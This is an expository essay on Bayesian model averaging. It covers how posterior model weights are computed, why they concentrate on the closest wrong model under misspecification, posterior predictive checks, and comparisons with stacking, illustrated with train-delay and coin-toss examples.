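# Bayesian model averaging as soft model selection, and what weights on AI timeline models mean

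## What Bayesian model averaging computes

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) is a statistical method for combining several models into one forecast. Each model gives a probability distribution for the unknown quantity. BMA averages these distributions, weighting each by the probability, given the data so far, that its model is the one that produced the data. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (Mattei, 2019) traces the idea to papers that Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys published between 1919 and 1923. The usual reason for using BMA, given in the tutorial *Bayesian model averaging* (Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues, 1999), is that analysts tend to pick one model and proceed as if it had generated the data, which makes them over-confident.

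*A Conceptual Introduction to Bayesian Model Averaging* (Hinne, Gronau and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a late train. A traveller on the platform thinks of three possible explanations: a serious accident (a wait of several hours), a hailstorm (about half an hour), or a slow freight train ahead (the train could come at any moment). Each explanation is a model with its own distribution of arrival times, and the traveller gives them probabilities of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.60. To decide whether to call a taxi, the traveller needs a single distribution for the arrival time and hardly needs to know which explanation is right.

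Suppose the chance of a train within ten minutes is zero after an accident, 0.2 after a hailstorm and 0.9 behind a freight train. If these explanations have probabilities of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.60, the averaged chance is 0.15 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.60 × 0.9 = 0.59. A traveller who considered only the freight train would estimate 0.9, ignoring a 40% chance that this explanation is wrong. Repeating the calculation for every possible arrival time gives the whole distribution, which can have several peaks, so its mean can be misleading. If the typical delays are four hours, thirty minutes and five minutes, the mean delay is about 47 minutes, which is unlikely under all three explanations.

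### Where the weights come from

Like the traveller, BMA starts with guessed weights, but it then updates them by a fixed rule that involves four quantities. Let $M_1, \dots, M_K$ be the models on the list and $y$ the data.

The *prior model probability* $p(M_k)$ is the weight on model $k$ before any data arrive. Many analysts make these equal.

The *likelihood* $p(y \mid \theta_k, M_k)$ is the probability of the data under model $k$ when its parameters (its adjustable numbers) have the values $\theta_k$.

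Nobody knows the right parameter values in advance, so each model also needs a prior distribution over them. The *marginal likelihood* is the likelihood averaged over that prior:

$$p(y \mid M_k) = \int p(y \mid \theta_k, M_k)\, p(\theta_k \mid M_k)\, d\theta_k .$$

*Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) describes a model's marginal likelihood as the predictive probability of the data, which is the probability, calculated before any data came in, of seeing the data that were actually observed.

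Bayes's theorem then gives the *posterior model probability*, which is the prior weight times the marginal likelihood, rescaled so that the weights add up to one:

$$p(M_k \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid M_k)\, p(M_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} p(y \mid M_j)\, p(M_j)} .$$

The BMA forecast for a new observation $\tilde y$ uses these as its weights:

$$p(\tilde y \mid y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(\tilde y \mid M_k, y)\, p(M_k \mid y) .$$

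In this formula, data change each model's predictions, by updating its parameters, and also change each model's weight in the average.

### A worked update

Two models describe whether a daily train runs late. The fixed model sets the chance of lateness at 1/2 every day. The flexible model sets it at an unknown constant $\theta$, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely beforehand. Both models start with weight 0.5. The train is then late on the first two days and on time on the third.

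The fixed model has no parameters to average over, so its marginal likelihood is (1/2)³ = 1/8. The flexible model's is $\int_0^1 \theta^2 (1-\theta)\, d\theta = 1/12$. The posterior weight on the fixed model is (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/12) = 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for the flexible one. The chance of a late train on day four is 0.5 under the fixed model and, after two late trains in three, 0.6 under the flexible model. The BMA forecast is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.54.

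The same answer comes out if one updates day by day.

| Day | Outcome | Probability under the fixed model | Probability under the flexible model | Weight on the fixed model afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | late | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 2 | late | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.43 |
| 3 | on time | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.60 |

Multiplying the probabilities in each of the two probability columns gives 1/8 and 1/12 again. So a model's marginal likelihood is the product of the probabilities it assigned to each day's outcome, using only the outcomes from earlier days.

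The flexible model scored lower because its marginal likelihood averages over all values of $\theta$, including the many that fit badly. This averaging acts as a penalty on flexibility. With $\theta$ set to 2/3, the model would have given these data a probability of 4/27, or about 0.148, which is more than 1/8. The evidence here is thin, though. The ratio of the two marginal likelihoods, the *Bayes factor*, is 1.5, and on Kass and Raftery's rough scale anything between 1 and 3 is "not worth more than a bare mention".

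The averaging also makes the weights sensitive to the width of the prior, a choice that often looks harmless. Yao (2019), in *Bayesian Aggregation*, gives the example of a model with one parameter, an unknown mean, whose prior is normal with standard deviation 10. The data lie close to zero, and the prior is already almost flat there. Increasing the standard deviation to 100 or 1,000 hardly changes the estimate of the mean, but it divides the marginal likelihood by roughly 10 or 100. Two analysts who choose different widths can therefore agree about the model's future predictions while their marginal likelihoods differ by a factor of 100.

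### Log score and KL divergence

The *log score* measures how good a forecast was by taking the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A forecast that gave the outcome probability 1 scores zero, and lower probabilities give more negative scores. Over the three days, the fixed model scores 3 × ln(1/2) = −2.08 and the flexible model scores ln(1/12) = −2.48.

These totals are just the logarithms of the marginal likelihoods, and Kass and Raftery point out that this holds in general:

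$$\log p(y \mid M_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, M_k) .$$

A model's BMA weight is its prior weight multiplied by the exponential of its total log score, then rescaled so that the weights sum to one. Kass and Raftery like this reading because it does not require assuming that one of the models is true. They are right about the score, but whether the rescaled number can be called a probability is a separate question.

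The log score grades a forecast on outcomes that have already happened. *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) grades it against the process that generates them. If $p$ is the true distribution and $q$ the forecast, then

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \int p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, dx .$$

The KL divergence is the average log score per observation that a forecaster loses by reporting $q$ when the truth is $p$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Suppose the train is late on 70% of days, independently from day to day. Forecasting 0.5 every day gives a KL divergence of 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.082, while forecasting 0.6, which is closer to the truth, gives about 0.022.

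KL divergence also gives the sharpest statement of what BMA is good for. Suppose one of the listed models is true. Let $w_k$ be the posterior probability of model $k$, $p_k$ its forecast and $p_{\text{BMA}}$ the averaged forecast. A forecaster who reports some distribution $q$ can expect to lose, relative to someone who knew which model was right,

$$\sum_k w_k\, D(p_k \,\|\, q) = \sum_k w_k\, D(p_k \,\|\, p_{\text{BMA}}) + D(p_{\text{BMA}} \,\|\, q) .$$

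The first term on the right is the expected loss from not knowing which model is true, and no choice of $q$ can reduce it. The last term is zero when $q$ is the BMA forecast and positive otherwise, so no other forecast has a lower expected loss. Clarke and Yao (2023) derive this in *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* for the unknown parameter values of a single model, and the algebra is the same when the unknown is which model on a list is true. But the left-hand side averages only over the listed models. If none of them is true, it no longer measures the forecaster's expected loss, and the BMA forecast is no longer guaranteed to minimize that loss.

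### Whether the true process is on the list

Statisticians' names for the possible situations here come from a 1994 textbook by José Bernardo and Adrian Smith. The definitions below follow *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017).

A problem is **M-closed** when the true process is one of the models on the list, but nobody knows which. Computer simulations can be like this because the programmer supplies the true process, and some problems in genetics come close. Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019), in *Rejoinder*, borrow an example in which a tumour transplanted into a mouse "takes" with probability (1/2)^*k*, where *k* is the number of genes involved. If *k* is between 1 and 10, there are ten models and one of them is true. With equal priors, if one of six transplants takes, the posterior probability is about 27% for three genes and 25%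 for two.

In an **M-complete** problem, a true model exists and is conceivable, but it is not on the list, typically because it would be too unwieldy to use. Clarke and Yao give the example of interactions between genes and chromosomal proteins. A biologist can believe that an accurate model of these interactions exists and still have to leave most of them out. Clarke, Clarke and Yu (2013), in *Prediction in M-complete Problems with Limited Sample Size*, think that most working scientists see their problems this way. They add that if the list includes a good enough approximation, the problem is M-closed for practical purposes.

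A problem is **M-open** when the true process is not on the list and nobody can write it down. Economics is the standard example. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) calls the M-open setting more realistic for economic modelling, even though most of the theory assumes the M-closed one. Some authors define M-open more strictly, as a setting with no true model at all. Their example is the works of Shakespeare, treated as a sequence of letters. One can predict the next letter better than chance, but Clarke and Yao write that no analysis would let anyone produce a 155th sonnet. The boundary between M-complete and M-open is unsettled, as *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) acknowledges. For judging BMA weights, the most important distinction is between M-closed and the other two settings, because outside M-closed every model on the list is wrong.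 Statisticians call such a list *misspecified*.

### What a posterior weight is conditional on

As Mattei explains, $p(M_k \mid y)$ is the probability that model $k$ is true, given the data, the priors over models and parameters, and the assumption that one of the models on the list is true. The last condition is easy to overlook because the weights add up to one whatever the list contains. In the train example, if lateness depended on the day of the week, both models would be false, but the calculation would still return 0.6 and 0.4.

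A high weight is therefore relative to the other models on the list. When none of them is any good, Mattei writes, a posterior probability near one only means that "this model seems less useless than the rest". The calculation can't fix this, so someone has to check the models against the data or think of a new one.

In such cases, Mattei proposes a looser reading of $p(M_k \mid y)$ as the probability that model $k$ is the most useful one on the list, and he grants that this is much less formal. The log-score identity gives this reading some support, since the weights track past predictive success. But the probability that a model is the most useful one can differ from the share it should have in the best blend. The best blend might include equal shares of two mediocre models whose errors cancel, even when one is clearly better than the other.

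Statisticians disagree about whether posterior probabilities are the right weights for combining models that are all wrong. Yao and colleagues call BMA flawed in the M-open setting, where with enough data it ends up selecting one model. They prefer stacking, which chooses weights by how well the blend predicts held-out data. Gronau and Wagenmakers reply that Bayes's theorem only compares models with one another, so using it does not require any of them to be true. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, thinks the method is sound but that people have mistaken its purpose. He describes it as "soft model selection", with weights that express only the remaining doubt about which one model generated all the data. The statistician Edward George, quoted in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, gave an older defence, that BMA can improve on a single selected model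 even when every model on the list is misspecified. His claim is compatible with Yao and colleagues' complaint, because averaging can beat picking one model and still do much worse than the best available blend.

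## Why the weights settle on one model when every model is wrong

Supporters and critics of posterior weights agree that, as data accumulate, nearly all the weight goes to one model, whether or not any model on the list is true. The proof takes a few lines in the simplest case.

### The odds between two wrong models

Take two models with no free parameters, and let the observations be independent draws from a true process $q$. Dividing one posterior model probability by the other removes the denominator they share, and taking logarithms turns the product of likelihoods into a sum:

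$$\log \frac{p(M_1 \mid y)}{p(M_2 \mid y)} = \log \frac{p(M_1)}{p(M_2)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(y_i \mid M_1)}{p(y_i \mid M_2)} .$$

The left-hand side is the log posterior odds. The first term on the right, the log prior odds, never changes. Each observation adds a term that is positive if model 1 gave that observation the higher probability and negative if model 2 did.

By the law of large numbers, the average of these terms approaches its expected value under $q$. Writing $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two models' distributions, and adding and subtracting $\log q(y)$, gives

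$$\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log \frac{p_1(y)}{p_2(y)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log \frac{q(y)}{p_2(y)}\right] - \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log \frac{q(y)}{p_1(y)}\right] = D(q \,\|\, p_2) - D(q \,\|\, p_1) .$$

So each observation adds, on average, the difference between the two models' KL divergences from the truth. After $n$ observations,

$$\log(\text{posterior odds}) \approx \log(\text{prior odds}) + n\,\bigl[D(q \,\|\, p_2) - D(q \,\|\, p_1)\bigr] .$$

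If model 1 is closer to the truth, the log odds rise roughly in a straight line, and the odds themselves grow exponentially.

The argument uses the true process only as the source of the data, so neither model has to match it. If model 1 is true, its divergence is zero and the gap equals model 2's divergence. If both are false, some gap usually remains, and the odds still grow without limit. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, call the closer of two wrong models the "less wrong" one and show that its weight eventually approaches one, although noise can favour the other model for a long time first.

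With more than two models, the same comparison applies to every pair, so every other model's weight shrinks exponentially relative to the closest model's as data accumulate. *The Bayesian Way* (2025), a review of Bayesian statistics, states that, for a finite list of models, the posterior probability of the closest one tends to one.

In *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, Shalizi (2009) points out that Bayes's rule has the same form as the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Models correspond to varieties in a population, weights to population shares, and likelihood to fitness. At each step, a model's weight grows if its likelihood is above the current average and shrinks if it is below. A variety can take over a population by being slightly fitter than its rivals, even if all of them are badly adapted.

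### A fair coin and two biased models

Suppose a coin is fair, so the true chance of heads is 0.5. One model puts the chance at 0.45 and the other at 0.6. Their divergences from the truth, in natural-log units (nats), are

$$D(0.5 \,\|\, 0.45) = \tfrac12 \ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.45} + \tfrac12 \ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.55} \approx 0.0050,$$

$$D(0.5 \,\|\, 0.6) = \tfrac12 \ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.6} + \tfrac12 \ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.4} \approx 0.0204 .$$

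The gap is about 0.0154 nats per toss in favour of the 0.45 model, which is tiny compared with the effect of a single toss. A head multiplies the odds for the 0.45 model by 0.45/0.6 = 0.75, and a tail multiplies them by 0.55/0.4 = 1.375. One head and one tail together multiply the odds by 0.75 × 1.375 = 1.03125, a gain of about 3%. These gains compound. A thousand tosses with equal numbers of heads and tails contain 500 such pairs, which multiply the odds by 1.03125^500, or about 4.8 million.

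The table shows the expected log odds. The third column gives the corresponding odds when the models start with equal weights, and the last column gives them when the prior favours the 0.6 model by 99 to 1.

| Tosses | Expected log odds, equal priors | Odds for the 0.45 model, equal priors | Odds for the 0.45 model, 99-to-1 prior against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 99 |
| 100 | 1.54 | 4.7 to 1 | 1 to 21 |
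| 299 | 4.60 | 99.5 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 598 | 9.20 | 9,900 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 15.39 | 4.8 million to 1 | 49,000 to 1 |

With equal priors, the expected log odds in favor of the 0.45 model reach the 99-to-1 mark after about 299 tosses. A prior of 99 to 1 against that model lowers the starting log odds by ln 99 ≈ 4.6, so the expected log odds take about 299 tosses to reach zero. They then keep rising at the same rate. Even a prior of a million to one against the model would take only about 900 tosses to offset.

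By 1,000 tosses the BMA forecast is 0.45 to six decimal places. That is further from the truth than the starting forecast of 0.525, because a blend of these two models can be more accurate than either one. The posterior also makes it nearly certain that the coin favours tails, since the only listed model that favours heads has lost almost all its weight.

The weight drifts to the 0.45 model if the true chance of heads is below about 0.525, and to the 0.6 model if it is above. The average term in the sum is zero at that threshold.

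With a smaller gap, the weights take longer to settle but still settle on the same model. If the second model assigns a probability of 0.44 instead of 0.6, the gap falls to about 0.0022 nats per toss, and the expected log odds take about 2,060 tosses to reach 99 to 1. The two forecasts differ by one percentage point, and for most purposes it wouldn't matter which one you used. Yao objects that in the limit BMA still gives the closest model a weight of one, however close the others are.

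### Why a blend gets no credit

There is a second way to see why the weights end up on one model. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews work by Bissiri and colleagues that describes the posterior as the solution to an optimisation problem. Applied to a list of models, the posterior weights are the values of $w_1, \dots, w_K$, adding up to one, that minimise

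$$\sum_k w_k \bigl[-\log p(y \mid M_k)\bigr] + \sum_k w_k \log \frac{w_k}{p(M_k)} .$$

The first sum is a weighted average of the models' log losses (their total log scores with the sign reversed). The second is the KL divergence of the weights from the prior weights, which penalizes moving away from them. Jewson presents this as a justification for Bayesian updating that does not need any model to be true, provided one accepts that these two terms measure the right things.

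The first sum grows with the amount of data, while the penalty can't exceed the logarithm of one over the smallest prior weight. After 1,000 balanced tosses in the coin example, moving from equal weights to full weight on the 0.45 model reduces the first sum by about 7.7 and raises the penalty by at most ln 2 ≈ 0.7. As the data grow, the penalty matters less, and the best choice moves towards full weight on the model with the lowest loss.

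The first sum also averages the models' individual scores instead of scoring their averaged forecast. If two models err in opposite directions and their blend does better than either, the formula does not include that improvement.

### Models with free parameters

Most models have parameters to estimate, so each one contains a family of forecasts. For a model with parameters $\theta$, let $\theta^*$ be the value that brings the model closest to the truth, as measured by KL divergence. Statisticians call $\theta^*$ the *pseudo-true* value, because it takes the place that the true value would have if the model were right. The drift in the log odds between two models then depends on the difference between their divergences at their pseudo-true values.

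Parameters also carry a cost. Bhattacharya and Pati (2020), in *Nonasymptotic Laplace approximation under model misspecification*, study the standard approximation

$$\log p(y \mid M) \approx \log p(y \mid \hat\theta, M) - \frac{d}{2} \log n ,$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the parameter value that fits the data best and $d$ is the number of parameters. The right-hand side is, up to a scale factor, the Bayesian information criterion that Gideon Schwarz proposed in 1978. Bhattacharya and Pati prove upper and lower bounds on the log marginal likelihood with this leading behaviour, without assuming that the model is correct. They do require the likelihood to behave smoothly near $\theta^*$ and the posterior to concentrate there.

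The penalty has this size because the marginal likelihood averages the likelihood over the prior. With $n$ observations, only parameter values within roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the best one fit well. For each parameter, a prior spread over a fixed range puts a share of its probability proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ in that region. With $d$ parameters, the average likelihood is therefore about $n^{-d/2}$ times the maximum, and the logarithm of that factor is $-(d/2)\log n$.

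For two models with $d_1$ and $d_2$ parameters and divergences $D_1$ and $D_2$ at their pseudo-true values, the systematic part of the log odds is

$$n\,(D_2 - D_1) - \frac{d_1 - d_2}{2}\log n + \text{terms that stay bounded}.$$

The penalty for one extra parameter is about 2.3 nats at 100 observations, 3.5 at 1,000 and 6.9 at a million. Over the same range, the gap in the coin example, 0.0154 nats per observation, grows from 1.5 nats to 15 and then to about 15,000. So the penalty can determine which family gets more weight when the sample is small or when the best members of two families are equally close to the truth, but any real difference in closeness eventually outweighs it.

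The flexible model from the train example, which leaves the chance unknown, shows the delay. If the coin is fair, the flexible model includes the true chance of heads, so this list does contain the truth. But after 100 tosses with 50 heads, the fixed 0.45 model leads the flexible one by about 4.9 to 1. The fixed model loses only 0.5 nats by being wrong, while the flexible model's penalty is 2.1 nats. The two are tied at about 590 tosses, and at 1,000 the flexible model leads by about 6 to 1.

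The width of a parameter prior has an even more limited effect. In Yao's example, widening the prior a hundredfold lowers the model's log marginal likelihood by about 4.6 nats, a fixed amount that about 300 tosses would offset in the coin example. *On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection* (2022) makes the general point that, in large samples, the comparison is more sensitive to sample size than to the choice of prior. With few observations or a very small gap between the models, the prior's width can still matter.

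### Berk's theorem and its conditions

The general result goes back to Robert Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966), which showed that under certain conditions the posterior distribution of a parameter ends up inside a set called the "asymptotic carrier". This set consists of the parameter values, among those the prior allows, with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. A list of models is a special case in which the parameter is the model's label. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits Berk with the first study of how a posterior distribution behaves when the model is wrong and the data keep growing.

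For a finite list of models with independent observations, *The Bayesian Way* gives three conditions for the weights to settle on one model. Every model must have a positive prior weight, since a weight that starts at zero stays there. Every model must also have a finite KL divergence from the truth. A model that gives zero probability to something that can happen fails this condition, and its weight falls to zero the first time that thing happens. One model must be strictly closer to the truth than the others. If several tie, the carrier contains more than one point, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never converges. A second paper, *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970), gives conditions under which the posterior does converge to a single point, again without assuming that the model is right.

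Later work removed many of Berk's restrictions, and Jewson's review credits Stephen Walker, Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart alongside Berk. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extended the theory to models with infinitely many parameters and added rates of convergence. These results still assumed independent observations from one fixed distribution, which rules out most time series. Shalizi replaced that assumption with the weaker one that each model's log likelihood per observation, measured relative to the truth, settles to a stable long-run value, so the data can depend on their own past in complicated ways. Chatterjee, Maitra and Bhattacharya built on this in *A Short Note on Almost Sure Convergence of Bayes Factors* (2017). They proved that the log Bayes factor divided by $n$ tends to the difference between the two models' divergence rates, even if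 the data are dependent and every model is wrong.

Some stability over time is still necessary. If the process changes so that one model predicts best in one decade and another in the next, a model's past log score may be a poor predictor of its future score. Shalizi doubts that the requirement can be weakened much further, because it is hard to see how Bayesian updating could work if "the past performance of the likelihood is not a guide to future results".

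An infinite list may have no closest model. Chatterjee and colleagues cover such lists, but only if some model attains the smallest divergence. Shalizi gives a case where none does. A process produces zeros and ones, with the ones always in blocks of even length. Each listed model predicts the next digit from a fixed number of previous digits, and the list has one family of models for every memory length. No finite memory is enough, because after a long run of ones the remembered digits don't show whether the run's length so far is odd or even. But a longer memory always helps a little, so the weight keeps moving to models with longer memories and never settles on one. The averaged forecasts still converge to the true probabilities. The familiar claim that BMA picks one model therefore applies to lists with a single best model, which include every finite list without ties.

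The theorems also assume that the calculation accounts for each model properly. In some more complex settings, the posterior can fail to settle on the closest model in samples of realistic size.

### What "closest" means

KL divergence is one of many ways to measure distance from the truth, and the model it ranks closest may not suit the purpose of an analysis. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) warn in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that the closest available model may give poor values for the quantities a scientist cares about, and may not even give the best predictions. The damage can range from none to severe, depending on how the model is wrong.

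Rare events have a particularly large influence because a model's log loss goes to infinity as the probability it gave to the observed event approaches zero. If one model gave an observation a probability of one in a million and its rival gave it one in a hundred, that single observation shifts the log odds by 9.2 nats, as much as about 600 average tosses in the coin example. Jewson notes that removing one outlier, or slightly changing how a model treats extreme values, can lead to very different conclusions. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) adds that if the outlier is a recording error, the parameter value closest in KL terms may not be meaningful or desirable. More data generally don't help, because they only identify the KL-closest member of the family more precisely.

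### Why the weights can't show a bad fit

The weights depend on differences between log scores, so lowering every model's score by the same amount doesn't change them. If we multiply every marginal likelihood $p(y \mid M_k)$ by the same factor $c$, then $c$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator of Bayes's theorem, and cancels.

Suppose each toss of the fair coin comes with a roll of a loaded die, which shows six half the time and each other number a tenth of the time. Both models treat the die as fair, which adds about 0.294 nats to each model's divergence, raising them from 0.005 and 0.020 to 0.299 and 0.314. The 0.45 model's divergence is now about 60 times what it was. But the gap between the two models is still 0.0154 nats, and after any sequence of tosses and rolls, the posterior weights are exactly what they would have been without the die.

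A list of models that are all far from the truth can even produce a confident answer sooner than a list of closer ones. If the true chance of heads is 0.2 and the two models are still 0.45 and 0.6, the 0.45 model is 0.138 nats from the truth, about 27 times its distance of 0.005 with the fair coin. The 0.6 model is even further away, at 0.335 nats, so the gap is 0.197 nats per toss. The expected log odds pass 99 to 1 after 24 tosses, compared with 299 for the fair coin.

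It is hard to fix this by adding a "none of the above" option to the list, because Bayes's theorem needs the probability of the data under each option, and "none of the above" doesn't supply one. Gelman and Shalizi add that even if someone could calculate that probability, including it would generally change the posterior a great deal, so analysts can't treat it as a small correction to their existing weights.

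They recommend checking each model directly against the data instead. In a *posterior predictive check*, an analyst uses the fitted model to simulate many new data sets and checks whether the real one resembles them. For 1,000 tosses of the fair coin, the 0.45 model predicts about 450 heads, with a standard deviation of about 16. Fewer than one in a thousand simulated data sets would contain 500 heads or more. So if the real coin lands heads 500 times, the check gives strong evidence against the 0.45 model, even though its posterior weight is 0.9999998.

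Gelman and Shalizi describe such a check in their work on American voting. Their first model allowed some states to lean more Republican than others but assumed that income affected votes equally everywhere. Graphs of the fitted curves against the survey data showed that this assumption was wrong. When they let the effect of income vary by state, they found a much larger gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated a posterior probability for either model. Comparing only models that shared the first model's assumption would not have revealed the problem.

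Other checks use the whole predictive distribution. For each observation, an analyst fits the model to the remaining data and calculates the predicted probability of a value at or below the observed one. If the model is right, these probabilities should spread evenly between 0 and 1 in a large sample. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) shows that under a misspecified model they converge to values that need not be evenly spread, so an uneven spread can reveal the misfit. If a model's predictions are too wide, for example, the probabilities cluster around one half.

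Applied researchers sometimes report both kinds of evidence. *The COS Absorption Survey of Baryon Harbors* (2020) compared models of the gas around galaxies, using Bayes factors to rank the models and posterior predictive checks to reject models outright.

Weights can also include a measure of absolute fit. *Comparing and weighting imperfect models using D-probabilities* (2016) proposes weights whose numerators are approximately $\exp(-n\delta_k)$ in large samples, where $\delta_k$ is model $k$'s divergence from the truth. The ratio of two such weights behaves like a Bayes factor, so it still grows exponentially in favor of the closer model. But a small weight can also be evidence of misfit, and the paper treats a value below 1/150 as very strong evidence. For the 0.45 model after 1,000 tosses of the fair coin, $\exp(-n\delta)$ is about 1/152.

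## The case for posterior probabilities as weights

Defenders of posterior weights start from the M-closed setting, where one of the listed models is true. If the prior is also right, no other way of using the data has a lower expected loss than averaging the models by their posterior probabilities.

### The optimality argument

A prior is "right" in this sense if the world behaves as though someone drew a model with probabilities $p(M_k)$, then drew parameter values from that model's prior, then generated the data. The BMA forecast is then just the conditional distribution of the next observation, given the data so far. Suppose a method responds to data $y$ with an action $a(y)$, such as a point forecast, and suffers a loss $L$ that depends on the outcome $\tilde y$. Its expected loss is an average over possible data sets:

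$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(a(y), \tilde y)\bigr] = \sum_y p(y)\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(a(y), \tilde y) \mid y\bigr] .$$

The conditional distribution inside each term is the BMA forecast. Choosing the action that minimises expected loss under that forecast therefore minimises every term, and so the total. This holds for any loss function, whereas the earlier KL argument covers only the log score.

The late-train models illustrate the guarantee. Suppose there are 2,400 series of trains, half from the fixed model and half from the flexible one, with a new value of $\theta$ for each flexible series. On average, 150 of the fixed series and 100 of the flexible ones begin with two late trains followed by one on time. The fourth train is late in an average of 75 of those 150 and 60 of those 100. That makes 135 out of 250, or 54%, which is the BMA forecast. Its average squared error over these 250 series is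 0.2484, compared with 0.2500 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.2520 for a forecast of 0.6.

The guarantee holds only on average across the series. In the 150 series that came from the fixed model, 0.5 is the better forecast, but three trains are not enough to tell which series those are. The guarantee also depends on conditions, which BMA's supporters state openly. Eicher, Papageorgiou and Raftery (2011) define a prior model probability on the assumption that one of the listed models is correct.

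### What picking one model leaves out

The usual alternative to averaging is to pick one model. Fragoso and Louzada (2015) cite a 1994 result by David Madigan and Adrian Raftery that BMA forecasts have lower expected log loss than forecasts from a single model.

A single model also gives intervals that are too narrow. If model $k$ has weight $w_k$, mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$, and $\mu$ is the averaged mean, then the variance of the BMA forecast is

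$$\sum_k w_k\, \sigma_k^2 + \sum_k w_k\, (\mu_k - \mu)^2 .$$

The second sum measures disagreement between the models, and picking a single model sets it to zero. For the traveller on the platform, the disagreement between the three typical delays alone gives a standard deviation of about 82 minutes.

Hoeting and colleagues tested BMA on data from a Mayo Clinic drug trial for primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease. *A brief overview of Bayesian Model Averaging* (Sroka, Lee and colleagues, 2006) reproduces the figures. The data covered 304 patients with complete records, 123 of whom died, and 15 variables that might predict survival. Each model used a different subset of those variables. The most probable model had only 17% of the posterior probability, and a model published earlier by two experts had 5%. Models that included urine copper had only 72% of the probability in total, even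 though a standard stepwise search gave that variable a seemingly decisive p-value of 0.009.

The tutorial fitted each method on half of the patients and scored it on the other half, which contained 61 deaths. For each death, it took the probability the method had given to that patient being the one to die, out of all those still at risk. The score is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so lower is better. BMA scored 217.1, the stepwise model 220.7 and the most probable single model 221.6. BMA's lead of 3.6 over the stepwise model is 0.059 per death, which means BMA gave the patients who died about 6% more probability on average than the stepwise model did.

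The tutorial also sorted patients into risk groups. Of the patients BMA placed in the high-risk group, 81% died, compared with 75% of those the stepwise model placed there. The statistician David Draper, in a comment published with the tutorial, gave those figures standard errors of five and six percentage points and called the result "hardly a rousing victory for BMA". He expected that repeating the split many times would show a real but small difference, because the data had hundreds of patients and only a dozen or so variables.

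The tutorial's other example predicts body fat from 13 body measurements, with 251 data points. Draper found that a regression using all 13 gave 90% intervals that contained 86.4% of the held-out cases, which was better than any model picked by the standard selection methods but not better than BMA. In a simulated data set ten times as large, the full regression's coverage rose to 89.2%. So most of BMA's advantage here came from the small sample, and an analyst with more data could have kept every variable and done about as well.

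More recent and broader evidence also favours averaging. Porwal and Raftery (2022), in *Comparing methods for statistical inference with model uncertainty*, compared 21 methods in simulations based on many real data sets. Three adaptive versions of BMA performed best across all the tasks, which included estimating parameters and predicting new observations. Raftery co-wrote the tutorial and is one of BMA's main developers, but the comparison included strong rivals such as penalised regression.

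### BMA against another way of averaging

Doing better than a single model is a weak test of BMA. *Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking* (Clarke, 2003) compares BMA with stacking, which sets the weights by how well the blend predicts held-out data. Clarke simulated linear regressions, so the true process was known and could be included in the list of candidate models or left out.

The simplest design has eleven possible explanatory variables and three listed models, which use variables 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. Each data set has 100 observations. The table gives each method's risk, meaning the average squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients.

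| Variables in the true process | BMA | Stacking | Most probable model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (on the list) | 0.03 | 0.043 | 0.03 |
| 1, 2, 4, 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 1, 2, 4, 10 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| 1, 2, 10, 11 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

BMA outperforms stacking when the true model is among the candidates. In the second and third rows, the true process depends on variables from more than one model, so a blend can come closer to it than any single model can. Stacking finds such a blend, while BMA does little better than the most probable model alone. In the last row, the two extra variables are in none of the models, so no blend can recover them. Clarke suggests that they act as additional noise, which BMA handles well.

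An appendix to the paper shows that if some share of the data sets come from an off-list process, a method's risk is the matching weighted average of its on-list and off-list risks. BMA is ahead by 0.013 in the first row and behind by 0.18 in the third, so someone who thought one of those two processes was the true one should prefer BMA only if the on-list process had a probability above the break-even point of about 93%.

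Clarke then varied the designs, using random coefficients and 50 or 100 observations per data set, and tried four versions of stacking. The next table uses the version that finds the best non-negative weights that sum to one, because BMA's weights have the same form.

| True process | Listed models | BMA | Stacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂, X₃ | five, including the true one | 0.043 | 0.045 |
| X₁, X₂ to the power 0.8, X₃ to the power 1.2 | the same five | 6.25 | 6.03 |
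| X₁ to X₅ | three, each with a different variable squared | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| six squares and products | six, with eight terms each | 0.19 | 0.14 |
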